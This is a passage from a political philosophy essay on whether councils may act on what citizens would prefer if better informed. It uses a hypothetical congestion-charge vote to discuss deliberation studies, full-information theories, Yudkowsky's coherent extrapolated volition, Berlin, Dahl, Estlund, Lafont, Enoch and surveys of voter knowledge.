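We can explain what is missing only by saying that the government does not do what the citizens want. That requires some way of combining their wants, which Riker has told us not to look for. Ingham compares this to riding in a taxi. The passenger controls where it goes if the driver would take him wherever he wanted, but he has no such control without a settled destination. A man driving his own car still controls it, even if he cannot decide where to go and drives in circles.

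Voters in a referendum are like the man driving his own car. If a law needs majority approval, any majority can block it by voting no, whether or not their preferences add up to a consistent will. The 595 blocked the congestion charge in this sense. The result followed from what the residents did, so nobody has to show that the town "really" opposed the charge. A council that acted on the 560 would take that power away from the residents, and would have to justify this by claiming to carry out the people's informed will, which is the kind of claim that Riker's argument makes suspect.

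Direct control is a better foundation for counting raw votes than a popular will, but it supports less than it may seem to. Ingham claims only that the idea of direct control makes sense, and offers some tentative reasons for valuing it, chiefly that citizens share it equally. The 125 residents of the centre who voted for the charge have an equal share of control, but they still breathe the fumes. Whoever writes the question also has a good deal of control, as the chair of the three-member council showed. Ingham doesn't think the idea of a government responsive to its citizens is hopeless, since political scientists measure responsiveness in plausible ways, although nobody has yet given a definition that works well in a cycle.

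### Whether discussion makes preferences easier to combine

Some advocates of deliberation accept that raw preferences may not combine into a coherent collective choice, but argue that preferences combine more coherently after people have discussed the issue. If they are right, this counts against the input claim.

The councillors' preferences form a cycle because Priya's ranking does not fit the others'. The options can be arranged from least to most restrictive: free driving, the charge, the ban. Omar and Lena each have a favourite on this line and like an option less the further it is from that favourite. Preferences like these are "single-peaked". Priya likes both ends better than the middle. If she came to rank free driving first, the charge second and the ban last, all three councillors' preferences would be single-peaked on the same line, and the charge would beat both alternatives.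 The economist Duncan Black proved that when everyone's preferences are single-peaked on one line and the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every other option.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion moves people this way. They used nine deliberative polls, mini-publics whose members answer the same questions before the briefing papers arrive and again at the end of the weekend. Six polls were for Texas electricity companies, and the others dealt with the British monarchy, the Australian republic, and an airport and shared taxes in New Haven, Connecticut. The polls covered thirteen issues, with samples of 132 to 343 people.

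For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and measured the share whose preferences were single-peaked on it. Among the three councillors the share is two thirds. Across the thirteen issues, the share of participants rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. It rose by 13.4 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention and fell by 0.6 on the three prominent ones. The largest rise, from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent, was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven.

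On ten of the issues the researchers could also split the participants by how much they knew at the end:

| Public attention to the issue | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +20.9 points | +13.3 points |
| Moderate | +13.0 points | +10.3 points |
| High | +8.1 points | −10.6 points |

Agreement on a favourite option rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so the participants did not simply come to agree. Discussion seems to have helped people see what they were disagreeing about, especially if they learned more. An experiment within the New Haven poll strengthens the case that discussion had a causal effect. Half the participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the airport first, and the rise on taxes came largely when each half was discussing taxes.

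Ingham's main doubt is whether discussion removes cycles. In the New Haven experiment there was a Condorcet winner before the discussion began, so there was no cycle to remove, and he would like to see discussion tested on a group whose preferences do form one. All thirteen issues in the larger study also had a Condorcet winner beforehand. List and colleagues generated a million random sets of preferences by computer and found that a Condorcet winner was more likely when more of the preferences were single-peaked. That supports the mechanism but doesn't show a weekend's discussion ending a real cycle. The study also doesn't test the divided budget, where the cycle would remain even if people agreed on two or three relevant considerations. To remove it, they would have to agree that only one consideration mattered.

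That would sometimes be a loss. Priya's ranking rests on a reasonable concern that the streets should not belong to those who can afford them. If discussion persuades her that traffic is the only thing at stake, the council can reach a decision more easily, but none of its members will still be thinking about fairness.

Even after complete success, the town would still have to choose a voting rule. The nine voters already have single-peaked preferences on the line from A through B to C, and B is the favourite of the voter in the middle. List and colleagues can fairly recommend her as a compromise. But the town will elect A if it uses plurality voting and C if it holds a run-off.

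## Defining what people would prefer after reflection

At the end of a deliberative poll's weekend, the organisers can ask the members what their new preferences are. Nobody can ask a fully informed version of Ruth, because that version has never existed. The statistician still counts her among his 560, so he must think there is a fact about how Ruth would vote if she knew more.

People often rely on facts about what someone would prefer if they knew more. If Ruth orders the soup without knowing it contains prawns, which make her ill, her husband can truthfully say she would rather have had something else. He can say so because only one of her beliefs needs changing and he knows what she cares about. It is less clear that there is a fact about what she would want after ten years of study, or if she were a kinder person. There are many ways to study for ten years or to become kinder, and they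 might not all lead her to the same view.

### Six ways to improve on Ruth's opinion

Idealising a preference means replacing it with the one the person would have under better conditions. "Better" can mean at least six things, and the table applies each separately to Ruth, who currently opposes the congestion charge.

| What changes | What happens to Ruth | Her view of the charge |
|---|---|---|
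| More facts | She learns that the council would keep the revenue and spend it on buses | For |
| No errors of reasoning | She stops crediting a trial of the charge with August's quiet roads, since she knows that August is always quiet | More firmly against |
| More time | Her anger about an unrelated council decision wears off | For |
| More experience | She spends a winter taking the bus, and her knees suffer | More firmly against |
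| Better character | She cares less about her own convenience, as she has long wished to | For |
| Discussion with others | She meets carers who would have to pay to visit housebound patients | More firmly against |

Each of these improvements is reasonable to ask for. The statistician can't resolve the conflict by making all six at once, because they affect one another. If Ruth cared less about her own convenience, she would mind the bus less, but she might also be more upset on the carers' behalf. Her final view would depend on how far each change went, and perhaps on which came first.

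### Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which he shows in what he does and says, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi had earlier called these "manifest" and "true" preferences. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Only medicine A would work, so Harsanyi concludes that Ron's informed preference is for A. He wants welfare economics and ethics to use informed preferences, though he admits that they are "theoretical constructs" which nobody can observe directly.

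Ron wants to get well, so one medical fact settles what he would prefer after reflection. Facts do not settle it for Harsanyi's drug addict, who enjoys the drug but already knows that it is ruining his life. Harsanyi goes by what the addict decides after thinking carefully, even if he lacks the willpower to act on it. People with the same facts may decide differently. Harsanyi expects most dying patients to want to keep taking their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

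Harsanyi also discounts preferences that he calls spurious, such as those of people who pretend to like something fashionable until they believe it themselves. This goes beyond correcting people's facts and reasoning, because someone has to decide which of a person's preferences are really hers. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* points out that it is hard to separate sound attitudes from flawed ones while still letting the person who holds them make the final judgment.

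In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly to see which of her desires survive. He thought that knowing the facts was not enough. Ruth may have read the asthma figures for her grandson's school without giving them much thought. Brandt would want her to picture the children struggling for breath.

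In 1986 Peter Railton imagined a version of a person who knows everything about that person's situation and makes no errors of reasoning. He asks what this informed version would want her ordinary self to want, rather than what she wants for herself. An informed Ruth might be happy to cycle everywhere but still advise the ordinary Ruth to keep her car because of her bad knees.

Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains why such theories are attractive. They make a person's good depend on something in herself, and we can ask what would motivate her if she were fully informed, even though nobody expects to be. But these are theories of what is good for one person, and someone who uses them to defend the 560 is applying them to a decision about what everyone in the town must do.

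### Extrapolating everyone together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wanted a definition that would cover the whole of humanity. He was asking what goal programmers should give a superintelligent machine if they had no right to impose their own morality on everyone else. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The machine would work out what people would want under four conditions:

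- If they knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- If they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. With another week's thought, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way.
- If they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of his volition.
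- If they had "grown up farther together". People form their views among other people, so the machine should not model each of them making decisions alone in a padded cell. It should include their influence on one another, though it may leave out influences that people would judge not worth having, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

The machine would then look for agreement among people's wishes. Unlike a majority vote, this process would also take into account how strong and clear those wishes are. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might give way to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent.

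Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise. "Spread" means that a person might end up wanting any of several things after reflection, and "muddle" means that her wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now, ranging from one she would readily agree with once someone explained it to one she would find incomprehensible.

His cautions would rule out most political uses of the idea. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too quick to interfere in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. By this standard, the council may tell Ruth where the revenue goes, but it may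 not count her as a supporter if she then votes no.

Yudkowsky thinks the machine should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing, because humanity may not want anything in this sense. He gives the result no moral authority, and he warned in the essay that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

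### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

The philosopher David Sobel doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he calls the approach "unworkable". A large part of his argument is that a person can learn some things about a life only by living it, so a mind that judges between lives would somehow have to live them all. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the two ways Sobel thinks this might happen.

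In the first version, one mind lives each life in turn and remembers them all. To judge the charge, it might live as an asthmatic child, then a carer, then a haulier. But it still remembers the child's life when it lives the haulier's, so it never learns what the charge is like for someone who has only been a haulier. In the second version, the mind forgets each life before it starts the next. Each verdict then comes from someone who knows only one life, and the verdicts may conflict.

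Sobel, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), says that the limits which full-information theories remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. For example, if Ruth had lived a thousand lives, she might not care much about parking.

The philosopher Connie Rosati calls the informed person in these theories an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that the advisor can speak for the ordinary person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her advisor must feel empathy to understand how this affects them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may have no more reason to follow the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because a chocolate-loving version of herself would.

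Rosati's other objection is about choices that change the person who makes them. One example in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) is the choice between a religious and a secular life, since we will come to value some of whichever life we choose. In Norlin's summary, an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that imagining such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible.

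A person may even come to prefer whichever option she rejected. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she does not. If she had lived both lives, she would know that each had made her want the other, which wouldn't help her choose.

These objections matter less for a congestion charge than for a marriage or a religious vocation, because few people change fundamentally when they have to pay to drive into a city. They would matter more in a fishing village's vote on whether to become a holiday resort.

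### The same facts in two orders

Even without living other lives, Ruth might reach different views by learning the same facts in a different order. Suppose she knows where the revenue would go and no longer leans either way, but has yet to learn that the charge would reduce asthma attacks at her grandson's school and that it would cost low-paid carers money they can hardly spare.

If she hears about the asthma first, she sees the charge as a health measure and the carers' costs as a practical problem that the council ought to fix. If she hears about the carers first, she sees the charge as a question of who pays. She still wants to help the children, but she doesn't want the money to come out of the carers' wages.

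Some invented numbers make the effect explicit. Let the children's health count 3 points for the charge and the carers' costs 2 points against it, and let whichever she learns first count double:

- Health first: (2 × 3) − 2 = 4, so she supports the charge.
- Carers first: 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, so she opposes it.

In both cases she ends up knowing the same two facts. The doubling represents a change in what she cares about, so it can't simply be removed as a bias. Removing it gives 3 − 2 = 1 and makes her a supporter, but she had no settled view of how much health matters compared with fairness until she learned these facts. Whoever picks the 3 and the 2 therefore decides that question for her, when the aim was to find out her own answer.

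Yudkowsky would call this "spread". For a whole population, he would let the machine try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, and stop if the second produced none either. That doesn't help if the two orders lead to clear but opposite answers, because the machine would accept the answer from whichever order the programmers had listed first.

### Replies to the objections

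One reply follows Railton in treating the informed person as an adviser. This partly answers Rosati, because what matters is what the adviser would want for the ordinary person, not the adviser's own tastes. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her. If Ruth wishes she cared less about convenience, advice that starts from this wish is not a stranger's advice. But Ruth can still reject it, and if she votes no after the council tells her what an informed Ruth would recommend, the reply gives the council no reason to change her vote.

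Another reply is that the judge of different lives does not have to be perfect. Gwern argues that Sobel's objections are much weaker if the judge can make mistakes, as every real judge does. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, another LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. He says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He also favours the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of letting possible versions of a person vote in a kind of parliament.

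Allowing for mistakes helps only where there is a right answer. Another commenter notices that the parliament recreates, within one person, the difficulties of combining many people's preferences. If three versions of Ruth ranked the charge, free driving and a ban as the three councillors did, their majority preferences would form a cycle, and there would be no single option that Ruth wanted on reflection.

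Small corrections are easier to defend than either the adviser or the parliament. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about the options, not to people who know as much as they are capable of knowing. A 2005 argument by the philosopher David Enoch, which a reader quotes in the comments on Gwern's essay, helps explain the difference. If the right time were whatever a watch showed, we would have no reason to replace its battery. Likewise, if what is good for Ruth depends only on what she wants, it is not obvious why anyone should improve her wants first.

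Fred wants the diamond, and it is in box B whatever he believes, so correcting him serves a wish he already has. Nothing comparable settles how Ruth should weigh health against fairness. If there is a truth about that, the council could look for it directly, without asking what an imaginary Ruth would say.

The order of learning doesn't matter if every order leads to the same view. If the children's health counted 5 points instead of 3, Ruth would support the charge by 8 points in one order and by 1 in the other. In this model, she reaches the same view in either order whenever one consideration counts for more than twice as much as the other. When neither does, a commenter on Gwern's essay would say that the options cannot be ranked for her, and that this is not a problem, since a good definition of baldness also leaves some cases undecided.

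### Which corrections have an answer

Whether there is a fact about what someone would prefer on reflection therefore depends on how much reflection has to change. The answer is clearest when people are mistaken about how to get something they want, as Fred and Ron are. Ruth is in the same position only if her sole objection was to the private operator.

Corrections that start from a person's own ideals are less certain. Fred would probably disown his plan to kill Steve, but most people have several ideals, and the result may depend on which one they develop first. When a person meets considerations she has never weighed before, what she would prefer after reflection is defined only if every reasonable way of learning about them leads her to the same conclusion. If she lived many other lives, or spent decades growing up among people who had also changed, what she would want might be different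 for each way of doing so.

The 560 includes all these cases. Suppose that the statistician has moved 155 opponents of the charge to the other side, and that none of the 405 supporters would change their minds however they learned the facts. If at least 96 of the 155 would switch regardless of the order in which they learned the facts, the charge has at least 501 votes, and an informed town would support it. If only 60 would, the informed vote lies anywhere between 465 and 560, and whether a majority supports the charge depends on what the other 95 hear first.

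## Who may say what people would think

Suppose all 155 opponents whom the statistician counted as supporters really would change sides, whatever order they learned the facts in. Then 560 people would support the charge if the whole town were fully informed. But somebody has to work this out, announce it and send Ruth the bill, and an accurate estimate doesn't settle who may do these things.

### Berlin's two selves

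The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), described how people come to think that it does. He calls a person free in the negative sense to the extent that nobody interferes with her, and free in the positive sense to the extent that she governs herself. The positive idea sounds harmless, but he thought it had led by stages to an excuse for tyranny:

- A person wants to be her own master, so that her decisions come from her own reasons and not from other people.
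- She notices that her passions can master her too. When she resists an impulse, one part of her controls another. She comes to think of the controlling part as her "real" self and of the rest, with its passing desires, as her "empirical" self.
- Somebody else claims to know what her real self wants. He may identify it with something larger that she belongs to, such as a nation, a church or a state. Or he may think that reason gives everyone the same answer, so that anyone who has reasoned correctly knows what all real selves want.
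- He forces her to do it, and tells her that he has not coerced her, because she is only obeying herself.

Some thinkers who took this route wanted to protect the individual. Kant held that there can be no experts in morality, because everyone has the capacity to reason about it. Yet he conceded that a law takes away none of my rational freedom if I would approve it as a rational being. Berlin thought this could lead to rule by experts. A legislator who wants to know what rational citizens would approve can consult only his own reason, and if an actual citizen such as Ruth objects, he concludes that she is irrational and needs his help. Fichte compared uneducated adults to children who cannot see why they must go to school, and wrote that "compulsion is justified by education for future insight".

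Berlin objects mainly to the claim that Ruth has agreed. He accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people in the name of justice or public health, when they would pursue these goals themselves if they were more enlightened. But he rejects the claim that they have therefore chosen what the official imposes, calling it a "monstrous impersonation". A council might tell Ruth that she voted no, that it thinks she is mistaken, and that it will charge her anyway for the sake of the children's lungs. That may be wrong, but it leaves her with a grievance that everyone can recognise. If the council instead announces that the town has chosen the charge, it denies that she has lost anything.

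The argument shows how appeals to a better self can lead to abuse, but not that they always do. Berlin says that the steps towards rule by an elite are understandable historically and psychologically, "if not logically valid". Ruth trusts her calm self more than her angry one, and she can ask for another week to think without giving anybody power over her. The statistician doesn't claim that all rational people agree, since 440 of his informed voters still oppose the charge. Berlin adds that an official could abuse the negative idea of liberty in the same way, by offering to protect a "real" man from interference. The danger comes when someone who claims to know a person's real self also has power over her and ignores what she says about herself.

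### Dahl on guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by people with this sort of claim "guardianship". Dahl (1989) gives one chapter of *Democracy and its critics* to the idea and another to criticising it. In an essay adapted from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he says guardians would need moral knowledge of the public good, practical knowledge of how to achieve it, and enough virtue to pursue it.

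Dahl defines a person's interest as what she would choose with the fullest attainable understanding of the results of that choice and its most relevant alternatives. This may differ from what she currently wants, so the charge may be in Ruth's interest even though she votes against it. Dahl therefore accepts the kind of question the statistician asks, but he denies that experts may answer it on her behalf.

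Dahl's principle of equality does not by itself explain why. In *On Democracy* (1998), he argues that governments must give equal consideration to the good and interests of everyone their decisions bind. A guardian could accept that and reply that he considers Ruth's interests more carefully than she does. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, identifies three arguments Dahl uses to answer this reply.

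There are three arguments against letting an elite decide what people would think if they were informed. The first is that no elite knows more about moral truth than the people do. A traffic engineer can predict how many cars a charge will keep out of the centre, but he is not trained to weigh a carer's wages against a child's asthma. The second is that rulers who do know the moral truth will not act on it unless the people control them. Guardians who own cars and cannot be dismissed can always claim that an informed town would want them to park for free. The third is that only the people can say who belongs to the elite, and guardians whom the town chooses and can replace are its representatives.

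Shaveko replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and he doubts that universal suffrage is morally justified. This is a fair challenge to the first argument, since some residents surely think more carefully about fairness than others. It is much weaker against the third, because the town still needs a way to find out who those residents are. Mill thought the wiser of two people had a claim to greater weight, but even he admitted that it was difficult to tell which of them was wiser.

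Dahl also argues from history that groups claiming to be superior have always used myth, religion, ideology and ceremony to make a weak claim look stronger. People who cannot count on controlling the government themselves would therefore be unwise to accept such a claim as a principle. He adds that people cannot be morally responsible for decisions they do not control, so if guardians imposed the charge, Ruth would share no responsibility for it, even if it was right.

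In Dahl's theory, the idea of fuller understanding requires a democracy to give its citizens adequate and equal opportunities to find out what would serve their interests. Ruth therefore has a claim against the council for the facts about the revenue, but the council gains no power to vote for her.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) grants the would-be guardian more than Dahl does. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are, but he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that those people should rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

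Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs something else to justify its authority. He proposes that a justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as a belief that one's own race should rule the others, but many mistaken views do. Even if the pope knew God's will, it would not follow that a government could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt it. Ruth can likewise doubt that the statistician chose the right variables, and on Estlund's view her doubt matters even if he chose correctly.

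Bryan Caplan had challenged this argument a year earlier, in an exchange on the Cato Institute's website, Cato Unbound (2006), about whether economists should have extra power over policy. In *The Bossy Majority*, Caplan argued that majorities boss people too, so a panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff is protecting consumers from being bossed. He added that if it is arrogant to give orders because you know better, it must be more arrogant to give them when you don't. Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* that majorities boss people. He said that his question was not rhetorical, since some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" does not make them so. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that knowing best is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy.

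Caplan is right that numbers alone don't justify anything, and Estlund agrees. If fairness were all that mattered, Estlund says, the town could toss a coin. He compares elections to jury trials. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Elections must also do better than chance, though they need not do as well as the wisest person in the town. So a defender of raw preferences who borrows Estlund's question must also show that voters do better than chance. If the 595 and their neighbours are worse than a coin at judging such matters, Estlund's theory gives the charge's supporters no reason to accept defeat.

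The accusation of circularity is harder to answer, because whoever decides which points of view qualify has the power to discount people's opinions. This power is more limited than the statistician's, because it applies to objections against a whole system of government and doesn't affect anyone's ballot. Martin's view of the religious minority would not qualify, but the clerk would still count his vote.

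### Lafont on the 54 in 100

The mini-public has a better claim to speak for the town than the statistician does, because its members are residents who actually thought the question through. But in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting such bodies decide for everyone else.

The usual argument for them is that the members resemble the town, so they conclude what the town would have concluded. Lafont replies that the members no longer resemble the town after the weekend, because some of them change their minds. If the council then follows the 54, it expects the other 900 residents to obey a conclusion they took no part in reaching and most of them would reject. Lafont calls this "blind deference", and she thinks it is incompatible with self-government, because the 900 cannot control whether the members' reasons are ones they could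 accept.

People often defer to others, including members of parliament whose reasons they never hear. But voters can remove an MP, and they can't remove the members of a mini-public that disbands on Sunday evening. Ruth might still have good reasons to trust the mini-public, since its members have no careers to protect and one of them may be a neighbour whose judgement she respects. If she votes for the charge because that neighbour did, she is deferring, but not blindly, and the decision is still hers. Lafont's objection therefore applies to giving the mini-public power, not influence. Lafont would have its members use their conclusions to challenge the majority and reopen the public argument.

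### Hypothetical consent

Defenders of the 560 might say that the 155 would agree to the charge if they knew more, and that this is a kind of consent. The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares relying on hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty man that there would have been water in other circumstances.

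Enoch takes a second objection just as seriously. Suppose doctors give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because she would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to live. But then her wish to live already justifies the transfusion, and her imaginary agreement adds nothing.

Enoch replies that the patient might have agreed for many reasons, such as fear of death, love for her children or a philosophy paper she wants to finish. The doctor does not need to know which. It may be enough that she would have agreed for some reason of her own, just as a biologist can explain an effect by saying that a substance dissolves in water, without specifying the molecular structure that makes it dissolve.

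To answer Dworkin, Enoch asks why we want people's actual consent in the first place. He imagines two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they could. One is a Christian Scientist, whose refusal would come from religious convictions at the centre of her life. The other is afraid of needles and regards his fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist would still be a kind of assault on who she is. What she would have said matters because it reflects her deep commitments. Enoch calls this concern "nonalienation".

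The other concern is "sovereignty", or who has the last word. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his. A person who is entitled to make a decision is entitled to have others respect the one he actually makes, even if he would decide otherwise under better conditions.

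Enoch thinks that political authority is largely about sovereignty, and concludes that attempts to base it on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". A dictator who governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. Enoch does accept that fitting those commitments counts in a policy's favour. If Ruth cares more about her grandson's lungs than about parking, a councillor has a good argument to put to her. But if she hears the argument and rejects it, he cannot claim to have her consent.

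### When nobody can ask

The strongest case for acting on counterfactual preferences is the emergency room patient who cannot decide for herself, and medicine has a rule for such patients. Under the "substituted judgement" standard, a surrogate, often a relative, makes the decision the patient would have made if she were able to. Phillips and Wendler (2014) describe this as a way to respect the autonomy of people who have lost the ability to decide, though they note that critics had recently attacked it.

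The main alternative is the "best interests" standard, under which the surrogate chooses whatever would be best for the patient. According to Andersson and Johansson's *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, most writers think surrogates can use substituted judgement only for someone who was once able to decide, because the evidence comes from her past values and choices. For newborn babies, these writers usually use best interests instead. Andersson and Johansson, however, argue that substituted judgement makes as much sense as best interests even for patients who have never been conscious. Britain's Mental Capacity Act 2005 combines the two ideas by requiring surrogates to act in a patient's best interests and to consider what she would have wanted when working out what those are.

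Substituted judgement seems right in these cases because the patient cannot speak, the decision cannot wait, and doing nothing would also be a decision. None of this is true of Ruth. The council has asked her, and the town can go another month without a charge. A surrogate usually knows the patient and reasons from the patient's values, whereas the statistician infers Ruth's opinion from how knowledge and opinion are related in other people. The transfusion also mainly affects the patient, while Ruth's vote helps decide what 999 other people will do.

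The comparison is closer if Ruth is in a coma on polling day. Her husband has known her for forty years and is certain how she would vote. He may be the right person to advise her doctors, but few people would let him fill in her ballot paper. Under section 29 of the Mental Capacity Act, nothing in the Act permits anyone to make a decision about voting on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. Ruth could have appointed a proxy while she was well, but that would have been an actual choice. Enoch's distinction explains why this seems right. Her doctors need to avoid treating her in a way that is alien to her, and her husband can help. But her vote is a power that she may or may not use, and knowing her opinions does not transfer it to him.

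The charge affects some people who cannot vote. Ruth's grandson is seven, and he breathes the air outside the school every day. Someone has to speak for him, but they can do so without claiming that he would have voted yes. They need only say that the fumes are bad for him, which is an argument about his interests that any voter can assess.

### Counts have authors too

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the 405 reflects officials' choices as well as the town's views. Officials wrote the question, left out some options and decided who could vote. If the statistician has too much power over the result, the officials do too.

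Raw counts depend on which options are offered, who votes and how the question is worded, and this is the strongest objection to treating them as neutral. Suppose that 100 of the 595 opponents object only to the cost for carers, and that all 405 supporters would accept an exemption for them. A charge with that exemption would pass by 505 votes to 495, though nobody's preferences have changed. The choice of electorate matters as much. If the council lets in 300 people from nearby villages who work in the centre, and 250 of them want the charge, the original proposal passes by 655 to 645. Wording can matter even when two questions seem to mean the same thing. In 1941 the researcher Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62 per cent would not allow the speeches, but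 only 46 per cent of the second group would forbid them.

Someone also has to decide the rule for winning. In 2004 a mini-public of 160 citizens in British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one for the province. The government put the proposal to a referendum in 2005, as Lafont would want, but required 60 per cent support, so the proposal failed with nearly 58 per cent.

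So we should compare these powers by how well the people they affect can see, contest and reverse them. In British Columbia, anyone could read the question and the threshold before the referendum. Supporters complained about the threshold, and the government held a second referendum in 2009, in which only about 39 per cent voted for the new system. Ruth can also read her ballot paper, but she can't see the options that councillors dropped in a private meeting. The statistician could be more open than the councillors if he published his data and every step of his model. Few residents could check his work, but a rival statistician could.

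The two powers differ more in how people can contest them. If residents say that the wording misled them, their complaint is evidence against the question, and the council may have to change it. If Ruth tells the statistician that he is wrong about her, he can honestly reply that she is speaking without full information, which is why he made the estimate. Because his method discounts her present opinion, it also discounts her best evidence against him. Berlin's legislator treats objections in much the same way, though more violently.

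Whether people can reverse a decision depends more on how the town elects its officials than on how those officials reached the decision. A council that imposes the charge because of the 560 can still lose the next election, as long as the clerk counts the ballots as people cast them. If officials corrected those ballots too, voters could no longer remove them. The 60 people Martin wants to exclude would find an ordinary count just as hard to reverse, which is another reason for Christiano's limit on majorities.

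The council could also let residents test the estimate of 560 votes for the charge by publishing it with the reasoning behind it, sending them a leaflet with the missing facts and holding another vote. If 560 of them vote for the charge, nobody needs to speak for them. If 595 still vote against it, either the model was wrong about them or the leaflet did not inform them well enough, and the council would have to talk to them to find out which.

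## Evidence on what voters know and whether it changes their votes

A council can learn how better informed residents vote by sending them a leaflet and then holding a second vote. Governments rarely do this, so political scientists have relied mostly on surveys. The findings matter to two arguments that depend on voters being moderately competent. Estlund's argument requires elections to choose better than a coin toss would, and Dowding's answer to Riker's critics requires voters to dismiss bad mayors more often than good ones.

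### What Americans know about politics

Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter collected more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked Americans over about half a century. In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), they reported that more than half the public gave the right answer to only 41 per cent of the questions, and at least three quarters did so for only 13 per cent. People knew about as much in the late 1980s as in the 1940s, although they had spent many more years at school. Men, white people and the better off scored higher on average than women, black people and the poor.

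The newest survey had similar results. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,034 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. About 65 per cent could name the executive, legislative and judicial branches. Asked which rights the First Amendment protects, 73 per cent named freedom of speech, but only 43 per cent named freedom of religion and 29 per cent freedom of the press. Nine per cent named all five rights and 24 per cent named none.

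These figures probably understate what people know. The first question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Constitution Day Survey 2025* (2025) was whether the person happened to know any of the three branches, so anyone unsure could say no. Many people who did not name all three still named one or two. Seventy per cent named all three, and 13 per cent named none.

Ruth can also judge a road charge without being able to name the branches of government. But some of what voters don't know does bear on policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Civics Knowledge Survey* (2026) found that only 56 per cent of Americans knew that people in the country illegally have some rights under the constitution. Many of the others presumably have opinions about immigration.

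### Opinions that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that many people had opinions at all on the questions pollsters asked. He compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65% took the same side when asked again two years later, and 50% would have done so by chance. If people had really been changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further over four years than over two. They had not, so Converse concluded in 1964 that most of the changes were random. He thought fewer than 20% of people had a real and stable opinion on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

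Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern. Someone with a steady, moderate view of private housing may agree with a vaguely worded statement one year and disagree with it the next. After Achen allowed for this kind of error, people's opinions looked much more stable.

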